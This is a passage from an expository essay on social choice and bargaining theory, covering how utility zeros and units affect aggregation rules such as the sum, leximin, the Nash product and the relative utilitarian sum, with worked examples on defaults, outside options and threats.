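The *d* in the numerator cancels as before, but the *d* in the denominator changes how much the party's utilities count. If the default is total failure, each party can gain at most 10, so we divide everything by 10 and Z still has the highest total. If the default is the status quo, A can gain at most 4. X then scores 4/4 + 2/10 = 1.2, Y scores 1/4 + 5/10 = 0.75, and Z scores −3/4 + 10/10 = 0.25, so X has the highest total. A's points count two and a half times as much as before because A has less to gain. The zero-one rule sets units in a similar way, but uses each party's worst outcome instead of a shared default.

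Ratios of totals depend on the zero as well. In general,

(*S* + *b*) / (*T* + *b*) ≠ *S* / *T*

unless *b* is zero or the two totals are equal. Z's sum is about 8% higher than X's when we measure from total failure (13 against 12) and about 17% higher when we measure from the status quo (7 against 6). This does no harm if we only want to know which total is larger. It can change a decision if someone uses the ratio to decide what to do.

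Traffic engineers do this with the "price of anarchy", the total travel time when drivers choose their own routes, divided by the lowest total possible. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (Shilov, He and colleagues, 2025) describes drivers who all use the same access road before choosing between two routes. Suppose the routes take 30 minutes on average when drivers choose freely and could take 20. The ratio is 1.5. Including an hour on the access road lowers the ratio to 90/80, or about 1.13, although the drivers behave the same way and still waste 10 minutes. A city with money to fix only one network might choose this one over another with a ratio of 1.3 if the model leaves out the access road, but choose the other if the model includes it.

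Their remedy is to measure savings from a reference cost, such as the cost at which a driver would stay at home. If the reference cost is 50 minutes without the access road, the best possible saving is 30 minutes and the actual saving is 20, a ratio of 1.5. Adding an hour to both the journey and the reference cost leaves the savings unchanged, so the ratio no longer depends on the map. It does still depend on the reference cost. If drivers would stay at home once the journey took more than 40 minutes, the savings would be 20 and 10 minutes, and the ratio would be 2.

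Even with the zero fixed, the units also matter. Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, subtract a baseline from each player's payoff in a game and then triple one player's payoffs. Both players behave as before, but the best sum divided by the equilibrium sum rises from 1.5 to about 1.63. The ratio stays at 2.25 when it is calculated with Nash products instead of sums.

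Finally, the offset matters if the options involve different numbers of people. If *n*(*x*) people exist in option *x* and we add *b* to everyone's utility, then

new total = old total + *n*(*x*) × *b*

and a larger population gets a larger addition. Two people at 5 have a total of 10, which beats three people at 3 with a total of 9. If we add 2 to each person's utility, the totals are 14 and 15, and the larger group wins. In *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, Roberts (2006) says that judging such cases requires an independent norm, above which an additional life makes things better. Where that level lies is one of the main disputes in population ethics.

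The same problem can arise when people count things instead of lives. *Scale invariance versus translation variance in Nash bargaining problem* (2011) considers barter, with a bike worth 8 to someone and a book worth 2. This person would give three books for a bike, since 6 is less than 8. If we add 5 to the value of each item, the books are worth 21 and the bike 13, and the trade looks bad. The paper concludes that bargaining theory must forbid adding constants to utilities, which is stronger than the example warrants. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem lets us add a constant to the utility of each outcome, and here an outcome is everything the person ends up owning. Adding 5 per item raises the utility of larger collections by more, so it describes someone with different preferences.

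### Which rescalings a rule must ignore

We can decide in advance which features of the numbers are arbitrary and ask which rules ignore them, instead of testing one formula at a time. The economist Amartya Sen introduced this approach in 1970. Kenneth Arrow had proved in 1951 that no satisfactory rule can turn individual rankings into a social ranking, and Sen wanted to know how far richer information would help. In his framework, a rule takes everyone's utilities and returns a ranking of the options. An invariance condition specifies which rescalings add no information and requires the rule to return the same ranking after any of them. Adding rescalings to the condition leaves fewer possible rules.

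At one extreme, each party has its own unit and its own offset. This seems the natural condition for utilities built from lotteries, but it leaves no acceptable rule if the ranking of two options may depend only on the parties' utilities for those two. Suppose option X gives parties A and B utilities of (10, 2), and Y gives them (7, 5). If we subtract 5 from A's utilities, X becomes (5, 2) and Y becomes (2, 5). These are mirror images, so an impartial rule must rank them level. We can then change both parties' units and offsets so that Y is still (2, 5) but X is (6, 3). Since (6, 3) is better for both parties than (5, 2), X must now beat Y, even though changing units and offsets should have left the two level.

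*Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) shows that, in general, no impartial rule can both ignore all these rescalings and favour whatever is better for everyone. If we give up impartiality but require that small changes in utility never cause a jump in the ranking, the only option left is dictatorship, in which one party's preferences determine the whole ranking.

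More rules become available as we treat less of the scale as arbitrary. The table gives the main classes. The theorems behind the last column also assume other conditions, such as impartiality, which vary somewhat from row to row.

| What is arbitrary | What we can compare between parties | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Each party's unit and offset | Nothing | Dictatorship |
| A common unit and each party's offset | Gains | Sum |
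| Everything except the order of all parties' levels | Levels | Leximin |
| A common unit and a common offset | Gains and levels | Sum or leximin |
| A common unit only | Gains, levels and distances from zero | Sums of powers |
| Each party's unit only | Proportional gains | Nash product |

The second row is the counterpart of the cancellation proof. In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) show that adding utilities is the only rule that ignores separate offsets and also meets a few standard conditions: the ranking of two options depends only on the utilities in them, the rule treats everyone alike, and a gain for someone that leaves nobody worse off counts as an improvement. Without equal treatment, weighted sums are possible too. Someone who believes that we can compare gains in utility but not levels therefore has a strong argument for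 adding utilities, and does not need a zero.

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, suggest where a common unit might come from. If an extra pound is worth one point to A and one point to B, whatever else they have, then pounds provide the unit and only the offsets remain free. Caradonna and Raines extend this to "virtual commodities", which work like the pound but need not be physical goods. They prove that a planner who relies on such a common unit, and otherwise accepts Arrow's conditions, must add the utilities. But the same preferences can have several common units, and sums in different units can rank the options differently.

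Leximin works like maximin but breaks ties by looking at the next-worst-off party. It is in the third row because it requires only level comparisons. Stretching the utility scale unevenly doesn't change its choice, as long as the stretch is the same for everyone. But giving A a separate offset can change who is worst off, which is why measuring from the status quo changed the maximin choice from Y to X.

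Roberts shows how much a common unit and a common offset leave out, though many economists regard them as rich information. Suppose a rule using only this information ranks (10, 10) and (8, 14) equally. Halving every utility and adding 5 turns these into (10, 10) and (9, 12), while doubling every utility and subtracting 10 gives (10, 10) and (6, 18). The rule must rank each of these pairs equally too, so it cannot become more averse to inequality as the inequality grows. It also cannot distinguish a society in which everyone is destitute from one in which everyone is rich.

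Once the zero is fixed, a rule can treat utilities above it differently from those below it. In the early 1980s, the economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson studied a class of such rules, which raise each utility to a power before adding and can give extra weight to utilities below zero. If we leave the power at 1 and count losses double, the choice among the three agreements depends on the default again. With total failure as the default, nobody loses, and Z wins with 13. With the status quo as the default, A's loss of 3 under Z counts as 6, so Z scores 4, while X and Y score 6 each.

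The Nash product, like Skyrms and Narens's product of pleasures, needs a fixed zero but no common unit. In their 2002 survey, d'Aspremont and Gevers show that this rule parallels the sum. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the Nash product ranks options by the sum of the logarithms of the gains. Multiplying A's gains by a positive constant adds the same amount to every option's sum, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Under standard conditions, a rule must be a weighted sum if its ranking stays the same when a different constant is added to each party's utilities. If utilities are positive and the ranking stays the same when each party's utilities are multiplied by a different positive constant, the rule must be a Nash product, possibly with weights. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), which proposes ways to train AI models on feedback from several groups of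 people, uses the Nash product as its main example so that a group whose utilities are on a larger scale doesn't dominate.

This class needs a zero at a known place. If A and B share a zero at an unknown place and each keeps its own unit, the shared zero adds nothing, as d'Aspremont and Gevers prove in their 1977 paper. Suppose we add 10 to both parties' utilities, double A's, and then subtract 10 from both. B's utilities are back where they started, but A's have gone from *u* to 2(*u* + 10) − 10 = 2*u* + 10, so A now has an offset that B lacks. A rule whose choices don't change under any of these steps can't change under all of them together. Its choices must therefore be unaffected by separate offsets as well as separate units, which leaves only dictatorship.

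All the classes in the table assume that the parties have the same kind of scale, but one value system might have a natural zero while another has only a ranking. Hedden and Nebel (2024) encounter this problem when they apply social choice theory to concepts with several dimensions, treating each dimension as if it were a person.

A default outcome provides the known zero that the Nash product needs, but using one means relaxing one of Arrow's conditions. In the impossibility argument, the ranking of X and Y depends only on the parties' utilities for X and Y. In their 2026 paper, Shilov and colleagues use a weaker condition from Roberts, which allows the ranking to depend on one reference outcome as well. Each party can then keep its own unit and offset, because subtracting the utility of the reference outcome removes the offset. If every option is better than the reference for everyone,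 the remaining rules are Nash products, with or without weights.

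## What does setting a failed outcome to zero fix, and what does it leave open?

Each value system's utilities have an arbitrary offset and an arbitrary unit. Assigning zero to the same failed outcome in every value system fixes the offsets but leaves the units open. Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number doesn't change which option has the highest sum, so only the ratios between the units matter. Comparing options by their summed utilities therefore still requires choosing *n* − 1 ratios for *n* value systems, or nine ratios for ten systems.

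A shared zero alone doesn't help someone who adds utilities, because offsets cancel when the sums are compared. Gonczarowski and Segev (2024), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, quote a similar remark from a 1957 textbook by R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa: the choice of zero is harmless in applications of utility theory, but "the arbitrary unit of measurement gives trouble".

With only two value systems, A and B, one ratio is missing. Measured from total failure, the three agreements were X = (10, 2), Y = (7, 5) and Z = (3, 10). Let *r* be the number of B's points that count as much as one of A's. The totals, in B's points, are

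X: 10*r* + 2  Y: 7*r* + 5  Z: 3*r* + 10

Z has the highest total if *r* is below 8/7, and X does if *r* is above it. Y never has the highest total, because a lottery with a 4/7 chance of X and a 3/7 chance of Z gives A the same 7 points on average and gives B 5.4 instead of 5. The shared zero doesn't determine *r*, so it isn't enough to decide between X and Z.

Maximin's choice depends on the units of utility as well as the zero. With utilities measured from total failure, maximin picks Y, but it picks X if we multiply B's utilities by 4, and Z if we divide them by 5.

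Garrabrant's *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism* (2022) uses two *Sesame Street* characters to show how much the units matter. Cookie Monster is a utility monster like Nozick's, so anyone who maximises the sum of utilities gives him nearly everything. Oscar the Grouch hates everything, and his utility never rises above a tiny fraction of a point, so anyone who follows maximin spends nearly everything on him. Since units and offsets are arbitrary, we could rescale any ordinary person's utilities to create either character. Garrabrant also separates the choice of units from the choice of how much weight each party deserves. A sum multiplies the weight by the unit, so the two look like one number, but people could agree on the units and still disagree about whether everyone should count equally.

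We could get the missing ratios from a second outcome that we treat as equally good for everyone, or from the distance between the default and each party's best outcome. Or we could use a formula that gives the same answer whatever the units are.

### A second anchor

The Celsius scale originally had two fixed points, the freezing and boiling points of water. Suppose A and B likewise agree to set total failure to 0 and some partial agreement to 1 on both their utility scales. The partial agreement must be better than failure for each of them, since otherwise one party's unit would be zero or negative. Each party's preferences among lotteries then determine the value of every other outcome, so A and B can't also stipulate that a third outcome is equally good for both.

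Whoever picks the second anchor can decide whether X or Z wins. If the partial agreement was worth 4 points to A and 2 to B on their old scales, each of A's points counts as 0.5 of B's, and Z wins. If it was worth 2 to A and 5 to B, each of A's points counts as 2.5 of B's, and X wins.

If we give the same partial agreement the value 1 for both A and B, we are claiming that they gain equally from it, which is the unit comparison we were missing. Two thermometers in the same boiling water are measuring the same temperature, but two value systems may have very different amounts at stake in the same agreement. We therefore need something outside the two sets of preferences to justify the claim. For people, such a justification may exist. Gonczarowski and Segev discuss a 2021 proposal by Marc Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber that fixes people's units at a poverty line, where their material circumstances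 are at least similar. It is harder to think of an equivalent for two moral theories.

### From the default to the best outcome

Another method is to divide each party's gain over the default by its largest possible gain and add the results. This gives Z when the default is total failure and X when it is the status quo. It also uses two anchors, but the upper one is the party's own best outcome, which can differ between parties. In *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, Pivato (2007) looks for that best outcome only among options that nobody finds worse than the default. This restriction makes no difference when the default is total failure, but it does when the default is the status quo, because A finds Z worse than the status quo.

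| Default | A's largest gain | B's largest gain | B's points per A point | X | Y | Z | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total failure | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | Z |
| Status quo, all agreements | 4 | 10 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | X |
| Status quo, only agreements both accept | 4 | 5 | 1.25 | 1.4 | 1.25 | excluded | X |

The default affects this sum only by changing how much one party's points count relative to the other's, but that change can be drastic. If A's default were worth 9.9, its largest possible gain would be 0.1, which would count as much as B's full gain of ten points. If A had nothing to gain, the formula would divide by zero. Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, derives the default-to-best sum from axioms and rules out division by zero by requiring that every party have something to gain. Peitler also requires that no option be worse than the default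 for anyone.

In *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, Nalebuff (2019) defends counting only acceptable options when working out a party's best outcome. If B measured its sacrifice from Z, A could reply that B was exaggerating it, because Z was never on offer. In the table, the restriction halves B's largest gain, which doubles the value of each of B's points. X still wins, but its lead over Y shrinks from 0.45 to 0.15.

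The formula assumes that going from the default to the best outcome matters equally for every party. Pivato acknowledges that this amounts to legislating that everyone's status quo is morally equivalent, and everyone's best outcome too. He tries to justify the assumption by imagining an arbitrator who must choose one rule for all future disputes. The arbitrator prefers rules that are better for everyone, ranks mixtures of rules consistently, and is indifferent about which party gets everything while the others stay at the default. Pivato proves that such an arbitrator can't prefer any other rule to the one that adds up the parties' utilities on this default-to-best scale.

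This argument depends mostly on the indifference, which already assumes that A's largest gain and B's largest gain count equally. That seems fair if A and B are dividing an inheritance, but much less fair if A stands to gain a biscuit and B stands to regain his sight. Pivato has another argument that doesn't assume this indifference. Suppose people know only that they will face a long series of random bargaining problems and are equally likely to be on any side of each one. For a certain class of such problems, the default-to-best sum gives everyone the highest expected utility of any rule that ignores offsets and units. But a rule that used information about who has more at stake could do better.

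In an example from Nalebuff, Abe and Bea are dividing a serving of broccoli, and neither gets any if they fail to agree. Bea wants all of it, while Abe wants only two thirds. Each bite takes Abe one and a half times as far towards his best outcome as it takes Bea towards hers, so the default-to-best sum gives Abe two thirds and Bea the rest. The Nash product gives them half each. Whether Abe's smaller appetite should entitle him to more broccoli is a moral question, and using the default-to-best sum means answering yes without any information about how much either of them enjoys the food.

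Nalebuff's main question is why failure should be the zero, when the parties could instead measure what they give up from their ideal outcomes. He once negotiated with a company 2,000 times the size of his own over how to split $5 million in savings. The larger company asked for 80%, arguing that money meant less to it, so it needed more to gain as much. Nalebuff's side replied that a company that cared so little about money could easily give up 80%. The default-to-best sum gives the same result from either starting point, because a party that gets 70% of its largest gain has given up the other 30%. Nash's approach gives different results, and when Nalebuff applies Nash's axioms to sacrifices, Abe gets one third of the broccoli instead of half.

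### Units hidden in the product

The Nash product doesn't need unit ratios, but Garrabrant shows that we can work out the ratio it implies. If there is a shared zero, if lotteries are allowed, and if everyone can gain at once, then we can choose units so that the option with the highest Nash product also maximizes both the sum of utilities and the lowest utility.

Suppose that A and B can use a lottery between X and Z, with total failure as the default. The best lottery has about a 59% chance of Z and gives average gains of 5.875 for A and 6.714 for B. If we divide each party's utilities by that party's average gain, the lottery is worth exactly 1 to each. X becomes (1.70, 0.30) and Z becomes (0.51, 1.49), so both total 2, the same as the lottery. No option has a higher total, and every other option leaves someone below 1. This rescaling counts one of A's original points as 8/7 of one of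 B's, the rate at which X and Z had equal sums.

The product therefore does imply a rate of exchange between A's and B's utilities, but that rate depends on the available options rather than on a judgement about how much A and B care. A new possible agreement could change the rate even if neither party's preferences changed. Caradonna and Raines reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They treat three rules as sums in different common units: the Nash product, the sum of utilities scaled from 0 to 1, and Harsanyi's sum.

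Peitler objects that the product can favour a gamble over both of its results, as it did with Adam's and Eve's pleasures. Suppose an arbitrator must give an indivisible item to one of two people, each of whom gets 1 from having it and 0 otherwise. Either award has a product of 0, but a coin toss has a product of 0.25. Under the default-to-best sum, the toss and the two awards each score 1.

Many people would say that the coin toss is fairer and the arbitrator is right to prefer it. Peitler replies that its appeal comes from things the example leaves out. People may feel better about losing a public toss than about being passed over, the toss is a natural way to break a tie, and it stops a biased arbitrator from helping a friend. To set these aside, he asks us to imagine an unbiased arbitrator tossing the coin in secret. He also cites the American Arbitration Association, which advertises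 that its arbitrators decide clearly for one side in over 94.5% of cases. The advertisement shows that the association thinks its clients want clear decisions, but a secret lottery could still have value as a way to treat people equally.

### A theorem with everyone's death as zero

The best-known argument for combining a failed outcome with a product comes from Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*. They wanted a rule for ranking all of a society's options, whereas Nash had proposed a solution for bargainers who could walk away. They assume an outcome, called the origin, that is one of the worst states imaginable for every individual, and they suggest using the outcome in which everyone dies. They decline to use the status quo, which may already be comfortable for some people and miserable for others. In the example with A and B, when utilities were measured from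 a status quo that favoured A, the product was highest for X, the agreement A likes best.

People's preferences among lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and everyone prefers every other option to the origin. Nakamura and Kaneko then place four conditions on the social ranking:

- **Pareto:** if everyone prefers one option to another, society does too.
- **Independence:** the social ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks lotteries among those two options and the origin, and not on what the options are called.
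- **Anonymity:** exchanging two people's preferences makes no difference.
- **Continuity:** the social ranking has no sudden jumps.

They prove that only one rule meets all four. It ranks options by

*W*(*x*) = Σ log[*u*ᵢ(*x*) − *u*ᵢ(origin)]

which gives the same ranking as the product of everyone's gains over the origin. For a lottery, *u*ᵢ is the person's expected utility.

The independence condition relaxes Arrow's in the same way as Roberts's does, with the origin as the reference outcome. From A's preferences among lotteries over X and Y alone, we can learn only which of the two A prefers. With total failure as the origin, we can also learn that A is indifferent between Y for certain and a 70% chance of X with failure otherwise, because A gains 7 from Y and 10 from X. Similarly, B is indifferent between X for certain and a 40% chance of Y. These percentages stay the same if we multiply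 either party's utilities by a constant. The condition allows society to use only these percentages when it ranks X and Y, so the ranking doesn't depend on the units in which we measure each party's utility.

We can now show that Y must beat X. Imagine a fourth agreement, W, worth (5, 4). Its product is 20, the same as X's at (10, 2). Since the units make no difference, we can multiply B's utilities by 2.5, which turns X into (10, 5) and W into (5, 10). These are mirror images, so by anonymity they tie. On the old scale, Y is (7, 5), which is better than W for both parties, so Y beats W and therefore also beats X. We can show in the same way that any two options with the same product tie, and we can extend this to larger groups by changing two people's utilities at a time.

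The theorem gives someone who rejects all unit comparisons a reason to use the product, provided that the origin is the right one. But the origin also affects how much each party's points count. Let *D* be the distance from the origin to the ordinary range of options, and *u* the distance above that. When *u* is small compared with *D*,

log(*D* + *u*) ≈ log(*D*) + *u*/*D*

so the rule behaves almost like a sum in which each point is divided by the party's distance from the origin. Suppose that everyone's death is 1,000 points below total failure for A and 100 points below it for B. The products are then 103,020 for X, 105,735 for Y and 110,330 for Z, and Z wins. If we exchange the two distances, the products are 110,220, 107,535 and 104,030, and X wins. A party that dreads death more, relative to what it has at stake in the choice at hand, has less influence over that choice.

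### Options that someone ranks below failure

The theorem needs everyone to prefer every option to the origin. If one party ranks failure above some option, the conditions can contradict each other. Write A's gain first, and compare (−1, 1) with (1, −1). In each, one party is worse off than at the default and the other is better off. They are mirror images, so an anonymous rule must rank them level. If the units make no difference, they must stay level when we multiply A's utilities by 10, and also when we multiply B's by 10 instead:

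(−10, 1) is level with (10, −1)

(−1, 10) is level with (1, −10)

But (−1, 10) is better for both parties than (−10, 1), and (10, −1) is better for both than (1, −10). So (−1, 10) beats (−10, 1), which is level with (10, −1), which beats (1, −10), which is level with (−1, 10). (−1, 10) would therefore have to beat itself.

Dropping the anonymity requirement helps very little. In *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, Weymark and Tsui (1997) assume that each person's utility has a fixed zero and a free unit, and that the social ranking is continuous. If all utilities are positive, only the Nash product remains, with or without weights. If utilities can also be negative, and society must prefer whatever everyone prefers, one person's utility has to determine the ranking. If society must also favour changes that help some people and harm nobody, no rule works.

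The product causes trouble even when someone is exactly at the default of zero, because it is then zero however much everyone else gains. For example, (0, 10) is better for B than (0, 5) and no worse for A, but both products are 0. Weymark and Tsui find that no continuous rule of this kind can favour all such improvements once zero is a possible value.

Even a natural zero doesn't prevent these problems. In *Extensive measurement in social choice*, Nebel supposes that wellbeing can be added up as lengths can, which gives each person a ratio scale like Skyrms and Narens's scale of pleasure. The scales still have no common unit, and Nebel proves that no anonymous rule can then satisfy the analogues of Arrow's other conditions. If the social ranking must also have the structure of a scale that can be added up, the only possible rule is dictatorship. If wellbeing were always positive, as length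 is, outcomes could be ranked by the product of people's wellbeing. Nebel doesn't assume this because he finds it hard to think of an account of wellbeing on which it would be reasonable in general.

We could exclude any option that someone ranks below the default. This is natural in a negotiation, because that person would walk away, but as a rule for a whole society it gives everyone a veto. A fanatic who would rather see everyone die than live under another religion could remove every option that tolerates that religion. If the fanatic ranked everyone's death above every available option, nothing would be left to choose from.

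We could instead look for a default so bad that nobody ranks anything below it, as Nakamura and Kaneko do. Death may not be bad enough, since some people say they would rather die than live with certain kinds of torture or slavery. A worse default increases every party's distance from it, but not necessarily in the same proportion, so it can change the rate of exchange between them.

The default-to-best sum handles options below the default better, at least arithmetically. When the status quo was the default, Z scored −0.75 for A and 1 for B, and the total of 0.25 was no harder to interpret than the others. The sum can subtract A's loss from B's gain because it assumes a rate of exchange between A and B, which a rule that ignores units doesn't have.

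### Tiny gains near zero

Ng (1981), in *Bentham or Nash?*, objects to the product even when everyone is above zero, because a tiny, perhaps barely noticeable change for someone with very low welfare can outweigh enormous changes for other people.

Suppose ten people each value a comfortable life at 1,000 on a scale where everyone's death is 0. Nine of them have such a life, while the tenth is at 0.001. A policy would raise the tenth person to 1 and lower each of the others to 500. Raising the tenth person's utility multiplies the product of all ten utilities by 1,000, and halving the other nine divides it by 512. The product almost doubles, so the rule favours the policy. Yet each of the nine loses as much as if they had traded a comfortable life for an even chance of keeping it or dying with everyone else, while the tenth person gains only about as much as from an extra 1-in-1,000 chance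 of a comfortable life.

A defender of the product can point out that calling the gain "tiny" means comparing units of one person's utility with units of other people's. If we multiply the tenth person's utilities by a million, the gain becomes 999,000 points, while the nine losses still total 4,500. So someone who thinks units can't be compared can't state the objection. But most of us would say that a comfortable life matters about equally to these ten people, and in that case the gain is small. The objection should persuade anyone who accepts even rough comparisons like this one, and they have less reason to want a rule that ignores units.

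One could also accept the verdict on the grounds that the worst-off person should come first. Many people do give extra weight to the worst off, but that doesn't by itself justify the exact weight the product gives them. Under the product, doubling one person's gain always makes up for halving another's, however many points each change involves. As someone's gain approaches zero, raising it can justify any finite loss to the others.

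Ng would add up people's welfare with equal weights. He bases the addition on Harsanyi's argument from rational choice under risk, and the equal weights partly on an idea from Edgeworth. People can't perceive arbitrarily small differences in their own welfare, so the smallest improvement a person can notice can count as one unit for everyone. If the tenth person can barely notice the change from 0.001 to 1, it counts as about one unit, and the nine losses presumably count as far more. This supplies the missing ratios, but it uses evidence about perception rather than preferences, and it assumes that a barely noticeable improvement matters equally to everyone.

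The product's defender can reply that a terrible enough default would leave hardly anyone close to zero. Suppose we replace everyone's death with an outcome 1,000 points worse for each of the ten people. The policy now raises the tenth person from 1,000.001 to 1,001, an increase of 0.1%, and lowers each of the others from 2,000 to 1,500, so the product falls sharply and the rule rejects the policy. If the default is the status quo, everyone starts at zero, and a policy that helps nine people greatly and the tenth a tiny amount can lose to one that helps the nine much less and the tenth slightly more. A distant default avoids these results because it makes the product behave more like a sum, in which each person's distance from the default determines how much their points count.

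## Which outcome counts as failure when people bargain?

Nakamura and Kaneko had to stipulate that everyone's death has a value of zero. Bargainers seem better placed, because there is often a fact about what each gets if they fail to agree. Two people who can't agree on a swap go home with what they brought. Economists call the resulting pair of utilities the disagreement point. Such facts are the strongest reason to think a shared default is more than a convention. But talks can fail in several ways, and sometimes one party can choose how badly failure would hurt the other.

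### Nash's solution and its rivals

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considers two people who could gain by collaborating in more than one way. He assumes that they are rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences, and that they can agree on lotteries. He gives the outcome without cooperation the value zero for both people and leaves their units free. Their agreement should then meet four conditions, the second of which he builds into his set-up instead of listing it:

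- **Efficiency:** no other available agreement is better for both.
- **Scale invariance:** multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number makes no difference.
- **Symmetry:** if the possible gains look the same from both sides, both people gain equally.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** if they would choose an agreement from a large set, they also choose it from any smaller set that contains it.

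Only the agreement with the highest Nash product meets all four conditions. To prove this, Nash rescales both people's utilities so that this agreement gives each of them 1. No available agreement can then give them a total above 2, because some lottery between it and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. Nash then considers a larger, symmetric set of agreements, still with no total above 2. By efficiency and symmetry, the two people would choose (1, 1) from this larger set. The real set is smaller but contains (1, 1), so by the last condition they choose (1, 1) from that set too.

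In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter without money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 points and Jack gains 5. The ball is worth 2 points to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so including it in the trade lowers the sum of their gains from 18 to 17. But Nash's solution maximizes the product of their gains, which implies a rate of 12/5, or 2.4 of Bill's points for each of Jack's. At that rate, the ball is worth more to Jack than to Bill.

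The independence condition is the most disputed. It explains why the Nash solution splits Nalebuff's broccoli equally, even though Abe wants only two thirds of it. If Abe wanted it all, symmetry would give him and Bea half each. His not wanting the last third rules out only options they would not have chosen, so the split stays equal.

In 1975 the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced this condition with another. Under theirs, if new options raise one party's largest possible gain and leave the other's unchanged, the first party must not end up worse off. Their solution gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain. Abe then gets two fifths of the broccoli and Bea gets three fifths, so each gets 60% of what they want.

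Kalai proposed a third solution in 1977, in which the parties' gains are in a fixed proportion. In the simplest version, the gains are equal. The other two solutions need only the default, but this one also needs a unit comparison, because "equal gains" has no meaning until we know how many of B's points match one of A's.

The example with parties A and B shows the difference. They value X at (10, 2), Y at (7, 5) and Z at (3, 10), and we now allow lotteries. The table gives their average utilities under each solution, in the original points. For the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, we calculate each party's largest possible gain using only agreements that both parties accept.

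| Default | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equal gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total failure (0, 0) | 5.9, 6.7 | 6.3, 6.3 | 6.3, 6.3 |
| Status quo (6, 0) | 8.9, 3.3 | 8.4, 3.9 | 9.1, 3.1 |
| Status quo, with B's utilities doubled | 8.9, 3.3 | 8.4, 3.9 | 10, 2 |

Doubling B's utilities changes only the equal-gains solution, which moves to X, the agreement A likes best. Changing the default moves all three solutions, and it changes the outcome much more than switching from one solution to another does, so in this example A and B should care more about the default than about which solution they use.

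Experiments don't clearly favour any of these rules. Nalebuff cites a 1974 study by Nydegger and Owen in which pairs of people divided tokens that were worth more to one person than to the other. Their agreements were closer to equal sacrifices than to equal gains. But in one game from a 1979 study by Roth and Malouf, three of nine agreements gave exactly equal gains and five more came close.

### Impasse, breakdown and exit

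Nash's four conditions don't describe how people negotiate. Later economists modelled the talks as a game in which two parties take turns making offers until one accepts. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) considers two reasons for the parties to settle. In one version, each refusal carries a small chance that something outside their control ends the talks. In the other, nothing interrupts the talks, but the parties lose something by delaying. Each version has only one equilibrium without empty threats. In that equilibrium, each party offers the other exactly what the other could expect from refusing. As the chance of breakdown or the loss from delay becomes negligible, the agreement approaches a Nash solution.

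The two versions have different defaults, though. If the parties fear a breakdown, zero is what each gets if the talks break down. If they dislike delay, zero is what each gets if the talks never end, and their patience also affects the split. For example, when two people divide a sum of money, and one discounts the future at 5% a year and the other at 10%, the more patient one gets two thirds.

Talks can also fail because someone walks out to take a better offer elsewhere. In a survey of this research, Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, show that an outside offer works differently from the other two kinds of failure. Suppose A and B are dividing £100, value money in proportion to its amount, and are equally patient. If A would get *d*_A without an agreement and B would get *d*_B, the Nash solution gives them equal gains, so

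A's share = 50 + (*d*_A − *d*_B)/2

Now suppose A has £30 to fall back on and B has nothing. The effect depends on when A would get the £30.

| A's alternative | A's share |
|---|---|
| None | £50 |
| £30 if something outside their control ends the talks | £65 |
| £30 if A chooses to walk out | £50 |
| £60 if A chooses to walk out | £60 |

The second row assumes that the risk of a breakdown is the main reason to settle. In the third row, A's threat to leave isn't credible, because A can expect £50 by staying. An offer of £60 matters only as a minimum that B must match. If we used it as the zero from which to measure gains, A would get £80.

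Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) compared these two ways of treating outside offers in *An outside option experiment*. The conventional method subtracts the offer from each party's payoff. They report that the alternative, which predicts that an offer is irrelevant unless the bargainer would take it, did well against this method. The distinction also matters for wage negotiations, where economists often use workers' other job options as the default. According to the survey by Binmore and colleagues, the default for bargaining during a strike should be what each side receives while it lasts.

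If both risk and delay push the parties to settle, the default lies in between. When the rate of breakdown equals both parties' discount rate, A's £30 counts as £15, and A gets £57.50.

These results depend on the rules of the game. If people bargain by telephone and can hang up as soon as the other person refuses, a "final offer" is credible in some equilibria. With three parties who take turns, any division can be an equilibrium if nobody is too impatient. So even when there is a fact about what happens if talks fail, we can't say which fact is relevant until we know why the parties want to settle.

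### Threats

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended his theory to people who can choose what happens if they fail to agree. Each person first commits to an action they will take if there is no agreement. They then bargain with the outcome of those actions as the default.

Suppose A can commit to filing a lawsuit if they fail to agree, and the suit would cost A £2 and B £12. The default moves from (0, 0) to (−2, −12), and by the formula above, A's share of the £100 rises from £50 to £55, even though A never files the suit. When people divide money this way, any threat that would cost the other party more than the person making it increases that person's share.

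A threat can even leave its target worse off than if the two had never negotiated. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) gives an example with two players, here called Ann and Bob. If each acts in their own interest, both get 3. They could instead agree on an outcome that gives each 4, or one that gives Ann 2 and Bob 5. But Bob can also leave Ann with −3 and himself with 2.

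| Default | Ann and Bob without agreement | Ann and Bob under the Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts in their own interest | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Bob carries out his threat | −3, 2 | 2.5, 4.75 |

The second agreement is a lottery that gives Ann and Bob 4 each with probability 1/4, and gives Ann 2 and Bob 5 with probability 3/4. Ann gets 2.5 on average, less than the 3 she would have had if nobody had made threats or deals.

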